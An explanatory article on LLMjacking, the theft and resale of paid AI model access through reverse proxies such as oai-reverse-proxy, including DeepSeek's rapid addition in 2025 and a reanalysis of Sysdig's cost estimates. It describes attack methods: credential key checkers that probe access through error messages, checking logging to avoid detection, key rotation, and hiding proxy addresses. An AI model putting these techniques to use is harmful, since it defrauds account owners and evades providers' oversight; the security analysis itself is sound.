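# Stolen access to DeepSeek models in early 2025 and the resale of AI access through reverse proxies

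## The proxy software and the first reports of stolen model access, 2023 to 2024

The security company Sysdig reported in *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) that people running proxy servers on stolen AI credentials had added DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, within days of its release in December 2024. They added the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 within one day of its release in January 2025, according to the report. Sysdig calls the practice behind these servers LLMjacking, which means using someone else's paid access to a large language model without permission, usually with stolen credentials, so that the owner pays.

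### Hosted models, keys and bills

A large language model is a program that produces text in answer to a written request, or prompt. The most capable models need more computing power than most customers own, so people generally use them over the internet as hosted models, which run on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from several developers through its Bedrock service, and Microsoft's Azure and Google's Vertex AI do much the same.

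A customer who wants to connect a program to a hosted model opens an account, adds a payment method and receives an API key, a secret string sent with every request. The provider bills each request to the key's account, so anyone who copies the key can spend the owner's money. Credentials for a whole cloud account carry the same risk, and they may also give access to much more in the account than its models.

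Providers bill by the token, which is a word or part of one. They charge for the tokens a customer sends and usually charge more for the tokens the model writes. A short question costs very little, but each message costs more as a conversation grows, because a chat program normally resends the whole exchange every time and the customer pays for all of it again.

Stolen keys were circulating openly by June 2023. Vice's *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys* described a member of a Discord chat server about ChatGPT who had searched Replit, a site where people write code together, for OpenAI keys that programmers had accidentally left in public projects. The member boasted of finding more than 1,000 working keys. One account behind them had a $150,000 spending limit, and a screenshot showed that $1,039.37 had been used that month. People could join the account through a website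 at no charge, and a second Discord server with more than 500 members offered free use of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. "In the end, OpenAI will likely foot the bill," the member wrote. OpenAI did not immediately answer when Vice asked whether it would.

When people share access like this, they all depend on one account and lose access if OpenAI closes it or the owner notices the charges. Handing out the raw keys would be even riskier for the person sharing them, since any recipient could copy a key, use it up or pass it on. A reverse proxy deals with both problems.

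### One request through oai-reverse-proxy

A reverse proxy is a server that forwards users' requests to another service and returns the answers, so users never see the credentials it uses. Websites commonly use reverse proxies. The one relevant to the stolen-access trade is oai-reverse-proxy, which Sysdig shortens to ORP, an open-source program for language models by a developer with the alias khanon. According to khanon's *OAI Reverse Proxy*, the program works with several providers at once (OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS Bedrock, Azure, Vertex AI and Google's Gemini service), rotates among many keys and includes basic user management.

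Suppose that someone types a message into SillyTavern, a chat interface popular for role-play. SillyTavern contains no model of its own, so the user has to connect it to one, and in this case the user has pointed it at a proxy. The message goes there together with an access pass, the credential that the proxy's operator has given or sold to the user. (The operator is the person who runs the proxy and supplies it with keys.)

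The proxy checks the pass first. *User Management*, a page of the program's documentation, describes three arrangements. The operator can leave the proxy open to everyone and limit how much each network address may send, set a single password for all users, or give each user a separate pass. With separate passes, the proxy records how many prompts were sent with each pass and from which addresses. The operator can also set a maximum number of addresses per pass, and the proxy disables any pass that exceeds it, which makes it harder for one user to share a pass with many people.

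Next the proxy picks a key from its key pool, the set of API keys that it draws on in turn. In an early version of the code, khanon's *oai-proxy / src /keys.ts*, the program first excludes disabled keys and, if the user requests GPT-4, keys that lack access to it. It then picks a free-trial key if any remain, and otherwise the key that has gone longest without use. The program marks a key as disabled when OpenAI rejects it or reports that it has hit a limit. This rotation gives a developer with several legitimate keys a steadier service, and it also lets an operator with stolen keys keep a service running after any one victim cancels a key.

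The proxy then translates the request. Each provider expects its own format, so the proxy accepts requests in OpenAI's format and rewrites them for whichever provider will receive them. Supporting a new model therefore requires a code change only in the proxy. Once an operator has made that change and added suitable keys to the pool, every user can use the new model through the same connection as before. A change of this kind added DeepSeek to the proxies.

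The provider receives what looks like a normal request with a valid key. It runs the model, sends back the answer and charges the key's owner. The proxy relays the answer to the user, streaming it as the model generates it if the user's program requests it. The proxy also adds the request to its counts, which operators can use to ration access. They can set a token quota for each user on each model, which keeps anyone from using too much of the expensive ones. They can also create temporary accounts, which suit trials or monthly subscriptions.

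The proxy also has a statistics page that shows how many keys it holds for each provider, how long the wait is and how heavily users draw on each model. In the early code, the page received only a short fingerprint of each key, not the key itself. Sysdig's figures on particular proxies come largely from these pages, which count keys but do not show where they came from. That limit matters for everything Sysdig later wrote about DeepSeek. One proxy had hundreds of keys for OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and Sysdig could say only that many were "likely stolen".

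None of these functions requires theft. An older description of *OAI Reverse Proxy* suggests using it to lend a friend access "via keys you own", or putting it behind an app so that users cannot extract the real key from the app. The proxy also blocks requests about billing and administration, so a borrower can generate text but cannot tamper with the account. An operator can use it for theft by filling the pool with other people's keys, because the program accepts any key that works with the provider and does not check who owns it. Microsoft later described the same software in its lawsuit over stolen access.

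According to *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), the project states that it will not use an AWS key if the account logs prompts, and gives "privacy" as the reason. This looks odd for a tool meant only for lending out one's own keys, because an owner who wants privacy can switch the logs off. The check is more useful to someone who needs to hide their use of an account from its owner.

### The break-in of May 2024 and the $46,080 estimate

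Brucato's report, which Sysdig published in May 2024, introduced the word LLMjacking. The attackers it described broke into a web server running an outdated version of Laravel, a common framework for building websites, through a security flaw that had been public since 2021. They took cloud credentials from the server, used them to enter an AWS account, and tried to access Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock.

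Sysdig's researchers also found the tool generating these requests. It was part of a key checker, a script that tests many credentials at once for validity, available models and spending limits. The checker did not yet cover DeepSeek, but it covered ten other services: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, AWS Bedrock, Azure, ElevenLabs, Google's MakerSuite and Vertex AI, Mistral, OpenAI, and OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models through a single account.

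A key checker can test a credential using only a service's error messages, without having the model generate any text. The service returns one error when the sender isn't allowed to use the model and a different one when the request is invalid, so the attackers sent a request with a deliberate mistake in it. An error about the mistake, rather than a denial of access, meant that the credential could reach the model and that the model was switched on. The attackers ran no genuine queries at this stage, so no generated text added to the bill. They also checked the account's logging settings to find out whether the owner would be able to read their prompts.

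Later checkers sorted credentials more finely, which showed operators roughly what each key could be used for. The scripts that Sysdig collected for its 2025 report grouped AWS keys by which Claude models they gave access to and whether they could be used to view billing. The scripts also looked up the subscription tier and usage limits of OpenAI keys and tested whether the content filter on an Azure account was active.

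Brucato's two pieces of evidence make it very likely that the attackers of May 2024 meant the credentials for a shared pool. The key checker's code referred to oai-reverse-proxy, and some of the requests to the compromised account carried that program's identifying label. Brucato also wrote that the attackers intended to sell access, but the report documents no sale, and the running proxy it shows as an illustration had no known link to the attack. Shared access was not always sold, since the pirate of 2023 had given it away. Brucato also mentions another possible motive, collecting model output as training data.

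The number that made the report famous is the cost to a victim, "over $46,000" per day. Sysdig sells products that detect attacks like this one, which is a reason to look at how it got there. At the time Amazon charged $0.008 for 1,000 input tokens on Claude 2 and $0.024 for 1,000 output tokens. Brucato took the average, $0.016. Amazon's default quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, a region being a group of data centers with its own limits, and Brucato assumed that the attacker would use four of them:

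- 500,000 tokens a minute at $0.016 per 1,000 is $8 a minute.
- Over 1,440 minutes, that is $11,520 a day in one region.
- In four regions it is $46,080 a day.

The arithmetic is right, and Brucato labels the result a worst case. It is a ceiling set by quotas, and no victim in the report lost that sum. To reach it, somebody would have to send and receive half a million tokens every minute, day and night, in four regions at once, without the owner or Amazon stepping in. The result also depends on an even split between input and output. With the same quotas, the bill would be $23,040 if every token were input and $69,120 if every token were output. (An attacker who did reach the quota would cause a second kind of harm, because the owner's own programs could no longer use the model.)

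Krebs on Security (2024), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported on an experiment by another security firm, Permiso, which published one of its own AWS keys on the code-sharing site GitHub as bait and switched on full logging. Within minutes someone was using it. Over two days Permiso counted more than 75,000 successful calls to the models, and the whole experiment cost $3,500, or about $1,750 a day. That actual cost is under 4% of Brucato's ceiling, even though the key was evidently in heavy use. The comparison is rough, since one bait key may not be typical and AWS eventually restricted the account, which ended the abuse. Still, it suggests that a stolen key is more likely to cost its owner thousands of dollars over a few days than tens of thousands every day, at least when someone is monitoring the account.

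### Who wants stolen access

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) is the first of the company's reports to describe in any detail the people using the stolen access. Sysdig could read the prompts from some sessions because the attackers had not checked whether logging was on.

Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock. Of these, 61,000 came within three hours on July 11, or between five and six every second, and another 15,000 came on July 24. Most other days brought a few hundred. Sysdig also reports a tenfold increase in requests during July, but two days account for almost nine tenths of the total, so the increase reflects two large bursts more than steady growth. The bursts show how quickly a stolen credential can go from idle to heavily used.

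About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig analyzed were role-play, in which the user talks to the model as a fictional character. Most of the role-play was sexual. English made up 80% of the prompts and Korean 10%, and the rest included Russian, Romanian, German, Spanish and Japanese. I would not apply the 95% figure to all LLMjacking, though the general picture is probably right.

The logged prompts leave out the careful attackers. Anyone who checked the logging settings and stayed away left no prompts to read, and by the summer some attackers were switching the logs off themselves. But the calls made with Permiso's bait key fit the same pattern. Almost all of the 75,000 calls were sexual, and some described the sexual abuse of children. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* concludes that whoever took the key was running a chat service in which customers talked one-to-one with AI characters.

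Stolen access appeals to role-players because role-play uses so many tokens. A session can run for hours, with a long chat history sent along with every new message. SillyTavern users have to supply their own access to a model, and at the provider's list price the hobby gets expensive. Someone who runs a chat service saves even more with stolen access, because they collect subscribers' fees while a stranger pays for the model. "They don't want to pay for all the prompting that their subscribers are doing," Ian Ahl of Permiso told Krebs on Security.

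Other users could not buy access even if they were willing to pay. Providers restrict sexual content, and some role-players who look for prompts to get around the restrictions lose their accounts. One commercial role-play site marketed itself to these users, greeting visitors with the question "Banned from OpenAI?" and offering uncensored alternatives from $5 a month. Permiso suspected that the site was connected to the traffic on its bait key, because almost every character name in the prompts also appeared on the site. The site denied any part in such attacks and said that it ran its own models on its own machines.

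Another group lacks legitimate access because of where they live. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies restricted their services in Russia, for ordinary citizens as well as the state. Sysdig recorded a long Russian prompt about a degree project, a chatbot that would let students look up their timetables and grades. Sysdig used names in the text to place the user at a university in Russia, and believes the user reached Claude through a bot outside the country that passed the prompts along. Sysdig recorded many more prompts in Russian, but only this one had enough detail to establish a location, so the size of this group is unknown.

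A few uses fit none of these descriptions. One attacker had a model write a script that would repeatedly query Claude 3 Opus through a proxy, discard the refusals and save the other answers to files. Claude 3 Opus was then Anthropic's most expensive model. This looks more like collecting text than chatting, and it is compatible with the training-data motive that Brucato raised in May.

AWS told Krebs on Security that its services had worked as designed and that Permiso had deliberately ignored basic security practice. AWS had flagged the bait key as exposed and limited what it could do, but the limits did not initially cover Bedrock. Around the time the article appeared, AWS added Bedrock to the services it blocks when a key leaks. This closed off one source of keys for one provider, but the proxies had others. Sysdig lists paid accounts and free trials, as well as theft, as sources of credentials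 in this market, so a key in a proxy's pool is not necessarily stolen.

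## DeepSeek-V3 and R1 in the proxies, December 2024 to February 2025

DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024. According to Sysdig, a proxy on Hugging Face, a site for publishing models and small web applications, supported it within a few days. The proxy ran a fork of oai-reverse-proxy, a copy modified by another developer, who had added DeepSeek to the code. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and the same developer added it the next day. Sysdig published its report on February 7.

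The code changes are older than DeepSeek's surge in media attention, though Sysdig wrote that it was not surprised to see DeepSeek targeted "within days of its media virality". Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025), published on February 6, placed the server trouble caused by worldwide demand in the previous two weeks. Both changes therefore came before the rush or right at its start, so the fork's author was probably following model releases rather than headlines.

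### Why one day was enough

DeepSeek designed its API to be compatible with OpenAI's format, so existing OpenAI software can use it after a configuration change, according to the documentation page *Your First API Call*. DeepSeek had the same text online in June 2024, six months before V3. When it released V3, DeepSeek (2024) listed "API compatibility intact" among the model's features. R1 needed even less work, since DeepSeek (2025) told customers to change the model name in their requests.

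Because oai-reverse-proxy already accepts requests in OpenAI's format, adding DeepSeek required very little translation. A maintainer still has to tell the program where to send the requests, give it a separate group of keys, and list the model names that users may ask for. Lawful software also uses this compatibility. For example, Tidyverse, a family of open-source packages for the programming language R, has a function for chatting with DeepSeek that is built on an existing function for any OpenAI-compatible service. According to its documentation, the DeepSeek function cannot handle images or extract structured data.

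If the fork's author did the groundwork for V3, adding R1 may have taken little more than a new model name. That would explain why R1 took a day and V3 took a few. The speed shows that the maintainer was attentive and the job was easy. It isn't evidence of theft, because a developer can write the code without a key and test it with a single key bought from DeepSeek.

### The code, the keys and the question of theft

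Sysdig's report dates changes to a program, but it gives no date on which anyone stole a DeepSeek key or on which a user first reached R1 through a proxy. Press coverage treated the dates of those changes as dates of theft. Nelson wrote in *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*, an article for the security news site Dark Reading, that attackers took only a few days to "obtain stolen access" to V3 and had access to R1 the day after its release. Techzine's *LLM hijackers target DeepSeek API* reported that malicious actors hijacked DeepSeek accounts "within days to hours".

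The evidence that the code supported DeepSeek is strong. Sysdig identified the modified code and a running proxy built on it, and a public code repository normally keeps a dated record of each change. The main limit is that the dates come from one author's fork, so they don't establish how quickly operators in general followed.

There is also fairly good evidence that proxies held DeepSeek keys. Sysdig reports finding several with such keys and shows the statistics page of one that listed 55. It says users were "starting to take advantage of them", but gives no usage figures. The count of 55 is the proxy's own and does not show how much credit the keys had left. Sysdig does not say when it saw the page, though it must have been before February 7. It is unclear whether anyone paid for this access. The proxy that Sysdig documents most fully did sell access, but its published statistics list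 keys only for OpenAI, Google, AWS and Azure, and show no DeepSeek use.

There is much less evidence that someone stole the 55 keys. Sysdig's phrase "likely stolen" refers to other providers' keys on a different proxy. When Sysdig describes proxies using stolen credentials more generally, it gives OpenAI, AWS and Azure as examples. The five key-checking scripts it describes test AWS, Azure and OpenAI credentials, not DeepSeek's. Sysdig doesn't identify any DeepSeek customer who lost a key or say how the operator got the 55.

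Even so, some of the keys may well have been stolen. An ordinary customer has little use for 55 keys, and the software's users included people shown to have used stolen credentials. But an operator who expects DeepSeek to close accounts also has a reason to spread legitimately bought credit across many of them. Given the trade's usual practices, it is reasonable to guess that at least part of the pool was stolen, but the report contains no direct evidence of this.

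An operator looking for other people's DeepSeek keys could have searched public code repositories, which Sysdig names as a popular source of credentials. The Security Ledger (2026), a security news site, reported that GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked credentials, had found more than 113,000 DeepSeek keys in public repositories during 2025. That is about 9% of the 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services that GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted for the year, a total 81% higher than in 2024. GitHub's Push Protection feature is meant to stop programmers from publishing credentials by accident, but GitGuardian found that it was much more likely to miss keys from newer AI companies, as DeepSeek was in early 2025. The DeepSeek count covers the whole year, most of which came after Sysdig's report, so it doesn't show how many keys were exposed in January.

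At the end of January, Fortune (2025) reported that the cloud-security firm Wiz had found one of DeepSeek's own databases open to anyone on the internet, with no password. Wiz said its researchers found it "within minutes" of starting to look, and that it contained chat histories, internal logs and "API Secrets". Despite the close timing, neither Fortune's article nor Sysdig's report connects this database with the 55 keys. The label "API Secrets" doesn't establish that the database held working customer keys, or that anyone besides Wiz copied them.

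### Why take keys to a cheap model?

Stealing access to DeepSeek seems strange, because the company published the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of both V3 and R1, so anyone could download and run them without a key. Its hosted service was also among the cheapest available.

The weights are useful only to people with a great deal of hardware. V3's weights consist of 671 billion numbers, called parameters. The model uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves computation, but the machine normally has to keep them all in memory. Even at one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, and the graphics card in a good home computer holds a few dozen. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that are easier to run, but they are different models. Someone who wanted to use the full V3 or R1 from an ordinary computer needed a hosted service.

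DeepSeek's low price is harder to explain away. When V3 came out, DeepSeek kept the price of its previous model for 45 days, then raised it in the second week of February. TechNode (2025) gives the price before the increase as $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* lists GPT-4o, then the company's standard model, at $2.50 and $10. *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, by the programmer Simon Willison, gives the same input price for the end of 2024. Anthropic charged $15 and $75 for Claude 3 Opus, the model most heavily used on the proxy that Sysdig documented in detail.

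The last column of the table shows the cost of a hypothetical role-play session of 100 messages at these prices. Each message sends 10,000 tokens of chat history and gets a 300-token reply, for a total of one million input tokens and 30,000 output tokens. The figures exclude the discounts all three companies give for repeated input.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Session of 100 messages |
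|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, promotional price | $0.14 | $0.27 | $0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3, later price | $0.27 | $1.10 | $0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $0.62 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | $2.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | $15.00 | $75.00 | $17.25 |

R1's figure is a minimum because it excludes the reasoning the model writes out before it replies. Even so, stolen access saved a DeepSeek user only cents on an evening's chat, compared with the price of a meal for a user of Claude 3 Opus.

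V3's low price weakens the case that the keys must have been stolen. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argued in 2026 that resellers turn to stolen credentials because they can't make money by buying access at full price and selling it at a discount. That reasoning fits Claude 3 Opus. Sysdig found one proxy that charged $30 a month, which would not cover two of these sessions with Opus. At V3's promotional price, $30 would cover about 200, or more than six a day. An operator who charged a flat fee could have paid DeepSeek in full for many subscribers and still made a profit.

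Proxy operators still have reasons to use someone else's key. An operator who already searches public code for OpenAI keys can collect DeepSeek keys in the same sweep with almost no extra effort, and a longer list of models makes the proxy more attractive. A stolen key also keeps the operator's name and payment details from the provider, and if DeepSeek objects to the prompts, it closes the victim's account. None of these motives depends on a large saving per message, though Sysdig doesn't report any of them for DeepSeek in particular.

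Scarcity was another reason for a few weeks in February. DeepSeek's customers pay in advance by topping up a balance, and at the beginning of the month the company stopped accepting top-ups because it was short of servers. Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand* quoted the company's notice to customers, "Existing balances can still be used for calls." The Japan Times (2025) reported on February 26 that top-ups were open again after nearly three weeks. In the meantime, a key with money on it gave access that a customer with an empty balance could not buy from DeepSeek. The suspension can hardly explain why the operator collected the 55 keys, since Reuters reported it only one day before Sysdig published, but it would have made any balance on them more valuable afterwards.

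Prepayment also limits the owner's losses. Someone who steals a DeepSeek key can spend only the prepaid balance, unless the owner adds more. A stolen cloud account is far more dangerous because the bill comes later. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, told Nelson about a man whose AWS bill, normally $2 a month, reached $730 within two or three hours. He shut the account almost immediately, but the charges were slow to appear, and Morin put the total at $10,000 to $20,000 for about half a day. AWS covered it. This is one secondhand account, but the total is close to the $23,040 that Brucato's worst case implies for half a day, so losses on that scale are evidently possible even if Permiso's bait key cost much less.

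By the time of Sysdig's report, AWS and Azure had added DeepSeek models to their services. A thief with a suitable cloud account could therefore use DeepSeek models without a DeepSeek key, and no prepaid balance would cap the loss.

### The cost table from ChatGPT

In its report, Sysdig estimates that running GPT-4 around the clock for a month costs $583,200, while running DeepSeek-R1 for the same time costs $7,101.08. According to the appendix, Sysdig got these estimates by asking ChatGPT, using the o3-mini model on the free tier, though the main text introduces the table of costs as coming "from OpenAI".

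The R1 figure contains an arithmetic error. In the appendix, Sysdig multiplied a rate of $0.00137 a second by the 2,592,000 seconds in 30 days. The result should be $3,551.04, half of what Sysdig printed.

The factor of two seems to come from how DeepSeek's input and output prices were combined. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. The two prices average $1.37 and add up to $2.74. At 1,000 tokens a second, the average price gives the stated rate of $0.00137 a second. At 1,000 input tokens plus 1,000 output tokens a second, the rate is $0.00274 and the monthly cost is $7,102.08, a dollar more than the printed total. ChatGPT apparently stated the first rate but calculated the total with the second. Sysdig called the result "a reasonable approximation for potential abuse scenarios".

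A larger problem with the GPT-4 comparison is that the two totals assume different amounts of use. Willison's *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* (2024) lists GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. At the average of $45, the $0.225 a second in Sysdig's appendix buys 5,000 tokens, five times as many as R1's stated rate buys. R1 at 5,000 tokens a second would cost $17,755 a month. For the same number of tokens, GPT-4 was therefore about 33 times as expensive as R1, not 82 times as the printed totals suggest.

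GPT-4 was also an odd model to choose by February 2025, when GPT-4o had been available for months at a twelfth of the input price. The same 5,000 tokens a second would cost $81,000 a month on GPT-4o at the average of its input and output prices, less than five times the cost of R1. That rate is high for one key, since it comes to 300,000 tokens a minute, ten times the limit OpenAI's GPT-4o page lists for the lowest paid tier.

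Other rows of the appendix are worse. One lists IBM Watson at $5 a second, or $12.96 million a month, for a translation service and a text-analysis service, neither of which is a large language model. None of these totals is a loss that Sysdig observed, yet the report's conclusion refers to "hundreds of thousands of dollars of losses for victims" without identifying a victim who lost that much. Nelson's article then repeated the half-million-dollar figure for GPT-4, attributing it to Sysdig's own "back-of-the-envelope calculations" without mentioning ChatGPT.

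## How access was shared, sold and priced in early 2025

Sysdig has stronger evidence about how people reached the models than about what the use cost. Its researchers keep decoy cloud accounts and log the prompts intruders send to models there. Some of these logs showed an attacker having a model write a script for use with proxies. The prompts contained temporary web addresses, which led the researchers to the proxy servers.

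Sysdig reports finding "over a dozen" proxies that used stolen credentials and later gives a count of more than 20 in all. It doesn't explain the difference, but the counts could both be right if the researchers could link only some of the proxies to stolen credentials.

### From a leaked key to a chat window

According to Sysdig, thieves took credentials from vulnerable servers and public code and sorted them with key checkers. One checker also activates Anthropic's models in an AWS account and then calls them, so an owner who has never used a language model could still be billed for one. Crystal Morin told Nelson that the man whose AWS charges jumped overnight used his account mainly for email. He found out early because he had turned on cost alerts, which AWS leaves off by default.

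The thief and the proxy's operator need not be the same person. Sysdig reports that people test cloud credentials for model access before selling them, so an operator can buy keys that someone else has already sorted. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in the company's catalog of attack techniques, likewise warns that an intruder can trade or sell the model access while the account holder pays. (Microsoft later divided the people in a similar scheme into creators, providers and users.)

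Once the operator has loaded the keys into a proxy, users need only its address and, on some proxies, a password or access pass. These details circulated mostly on the anonymous message board 4chan and on Discord, in communities devoted to role-play and sexual content. 4chan deletes old threads, so members kept lasting information on Rentry, a site where anyone can publish a page of text and edit it later. When a proxy moved, its operator could put the new address on the same page.

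Graphika, a company that studies online communities, found the same market while researching harmful chatbot characters. Its report *Character Flaws* describes 4chan and Discord users reselling access to API keys, and counts eight services on 4chan that helped people reach commercial models. One shop, linked from a Rentry page, sold keys for GPT-4, Gemini and Claude for cryptocurrency. Graphika also found a public script for checking whether keys still worked. These findings support Sysdig's account of the sales and the channels used, but they don't establish how the sellers got their keys. The eight services may overlap with Sysdig's 20 proxies, so the two counts can't be added.

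Graphika found that 4chan users regularly updated a Rentry page rating new models for role-play. Because users compare models this closely, operators have a reason to add new ones quickly, as the maintainer of the modified proxy did with DeepSeek. Nelson mentions that people also used proxies for school essays and, in Iran, China and Russia, to get around bans on ChatGPT.

### Public, private and paid proxies

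The proxies in these communities were either public or private, and some of the private ones sold access passes. Public, private and paid proxies could all run on the same software, because they differed mainly in who could use them.

A free public proxy admits anyone who has its URL. Its main problem is that a few heavy users can exhaust the keys for everybody. khanon's program can limit how much each IP address sends, and can also require an anonymous visitor's computer to solve a small calculation before it grants access. One person chatting will hardly notice the delay, but it slows down anyone who tries to automate heavy use.

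A private proxy admits only people who have a password or an access pass from the operator. With fewer users, the keys last longer and the proxy attracts less attention. Sysdig says a password also hides how many keys the proxy has, because outsiders can't open its statistics page. Some operators also recorded every failed login to deter guessing.

Many operators, free or paid, reached their users through temporary web addresses. A tunneling service supplies the address and forwards traffic to the real server, hiding its location from visitors. This makes it harder for a provider or an investigator to identify the hosting company and get the server shut down. The operator can also replace an address that has spread too widely. Some operators hid parts of the address in the text of a Rentry page, where a person could piece them together but a program that collects links would miss them.

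Secrecy also created risks for customers. A buyer who paid an anonymous seller in cryptocurrency for access to a server that could move the next day had little chance of a refund. Sysdig writes that "scams abound" in these groups, but gives no examples or estimate of how often buyers lost money. Buyers also had to trust the operator with their conversations, because khanon's program has an option to log every prompt and answer in full. Some developers advertised modified versions of the proxy that they promised would keep prompts private.

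### A proxy that charged $30 a month

The best figures on the trade come from one paid proxy, which sold a 30-day access pass for $30 through an online shop. Its statistics page reset whenever the operator restarted the program, so the figures Sysdig captured cover about 4.6 days. In that time, the proxy handled 132,651 requests and 2.213 billion tokens.

That is one request every three seconds, around the clock. The page listed 18 active users when it was captured. If that number was typical, each active user sent about one message a minute, a natural pace for someone reading a reply and typing an answer.

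The average request was about 16,700 tokens, more than anyone could type in a minute, so most of it must have been text that the chat program sent automatically, such as a character description and the conversation so far. Long conversation histories are normal in role-play, which was the main use in Sysdig's 2024 sample.

The page listed 32 OpenAI keys, but these belonged to only 13 organizations (the accounts that OpenAI bills), so a key count can be much higher than the number of possible victims. The page also listed two Google keys, one Azure key and one AWS key.

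The single AWS key is surprising, because the Claude models on AWS handled two thirds of all the tokens. Nelson explains that operators spread use over dozens or hundreds of keys so that no owner's bill rises enough to alarm them. The statistics don't show whether one account handled all the AWS use or the operator went through several AWS keys during the 4.6 days and had one left.

### Was the use worth $21,868 or $49,596?

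The proxy's software calculated the cost of all this use as $21,868. It priced every token as input, which makes the result too low because output costs more, according to a comment in its code. To correct for this, Sysdig priced every token at the average of the input and output prices, which gave $49,596.

The average is right only if half the tokens are output. For a request of 16,700 tokens, the reply would have to be more than 8,300 tokens, or about 6,300 words at Anthropic's rule of thumb of three quarters of a word per token. People who send a message every minute aren't reading replies that long.

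Claude 3 Opus could produce at most 4,096 tokens per reply on Bedrock, according to AI Cost Lab's *Anthropic.Claude 3 Opus 20240229 V1:0* (2024), a page of prices and limits. If requests to Opus were of average length, output made up less than a quarter of its tokens even if every reply reached that limit, so an even split between input and output was impossible. The newer version of GPT-4o could produce up to 16,384 tokens per reply, as Willison (2024) noted, which made an even split possible but still very unlikely in a chat.

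Ordinary traffic gives a better idea of the split between input and output. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter use, found that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 between early 2024 and late 2025, while the average reply grew from about 150 tokens to 400. Output therefore fell from roughly 9% of the total to 6%. Requests on the $30 proxy were more than twice as long as the later average, and a long chat history does not make the next reply longer, so output's share there was probably lower still. At 3%, the average reply would be 500 tokens, or about 375 words, which is plausible for role-play.

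The assumed share of output tokens matters most for Claude 3 Opus, the most heavily used model, with 865.59 million tokens. At $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, Sysdig's method gives a bill of $38,952. The bill would be about $14,500 if 3% of the tokens were output, and about $17,700 at OpenRouter's 9%.

The software's own total has a different fault, which skews it in the opposite direction. Dividing the dollars by the tokens on each line of the statistics gives the price used, which was $5 per million tokens for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs* (2024) announced a new version in August 2024 that halved the input price to $2.50 and cut the output price by a third. Only customers who switched got the lower prices, but by early 2025 most users had little reason to stay with the more expensive version.

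For the Claude models other than Opus, the software charged $8. On Anthropic's later price list, only the Opus models cost that much or more for input, at $15. But Amazon charged $8 for Claude 2 in Brucato's May 2024 calculation, so the software was probably still applying Claude 2's price to the whole group. By then users could choose better models, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both cost $3 for input and $15 for output.

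The table shows the total recalculated with the newer GPT-4o price and with Sonnet's price for the other Claude models. The smaller lines keep the software's values because they hardly affect the total.

| Model | Tokens, millions | Software's value | Newer prices, 3% output | Newer prices, 50% output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 865.59 | $12,984 | $14,542 | $38,952 |
| Other Claude models | 605.45 | $4,844 | $2,034 | $5,449 |
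| GPT-4o | 694.17 | $3,471 | $1,892 | $4,339 |
| All others | 47.75 | $570 | $570 | $570 |
| Total | 2,212.96 | $21,868 | $19,038 | $49,309 |

The last column is within 1% of Sysdig's $49,596, so Sysdig seems to have used up-to-date prices, and its estimate is too high almost entirely because of the assumption about output.

The software's total is fairly accurate because its two errors nearly cancel out. It left out the extra cost of output but used too high a price for GPT-4o and probably for Sonnet. With newer prices, its $21,868 would be exactly right if about 7% of the tokens were output. A reasonable estimate of the list price is $19,000 to $23,000, assuming that 3% to 9% of the tokens were output. The real bills may have been lower. Anthropic, for example, charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has stored from an earlier request, and chats that resend their history contain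 a lot of such text. The statistics don't show whether the proxy used this discount.

These figures also allow a rare check on Brucato's worst case of $46,080 a day for Claude 2. Sysdig later suggested that the worst case could be two to three times as high for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus. Claude use on this proxy, most of it Opus, cost about $16,600 in 4.6 days at 3% output, or $3,600 a day. That is about twice the daily cost of Permiso's bait key and less than a tenth of the $46,080 worst case. It would still be a large bill for a small company if a single account were charged for all of it.

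### What a $30 pass could pay for

By the software's count, the use cost $21,868 in 4.6 days, or about $143,000 in 30 days. An operator who paid list price would need to sell about 4,800 30-day passes at $30 each to cover that. At the lower total of $19,038, the number would be about 4,200.

The proxy's traffic seems too low for 4,200 subscribers. The proxy handled about 29,000 requests a day, or about seven per subscriber, and an active user sent seven messages in less than ten minutes. Thousands of people may have paid $30 a month and barely used the service, but people who buy unlimited role-play usually use it a lot.

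Suppose instead that 18 people were online at any time and that the average subscriber used the proxy for an hour a day. The proxy would then have about 430 subscribers, who together would pay about $13,000 a month for use that would cost $125,000 at list price. At two hours a day, both the number of subscribers and the income would halve. The one-hour figure is an assumption, and Sysdig does not report how many passes the operator sold, so the real income could be much higher or lower. But it would have to be about ten times this estimate for the operator to break even at list price.

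The operator therefore very likely paid much less than list price. Stolen keys are the most obvious explanation, and Unit 42 later gave the same explanation for resellers who undercut the providers. But the operator could also have used free trial credit or accounts with bills that nobody intended to pay, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which. Sysdig presents the account owners as the victims but doesn't identify any owner whose key was on this proxy.

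The operator's profit is just as uncertain. An operator who stole the keys would have paid little more than the cost of a server, while one who bought them from a thief may have spent much of the income on replacements as providers closed the accounts. The $125,000 is roughly what the providers would have charged for a month. The operator's income can't be inferred from it, since few of these customers would have paid the full price.

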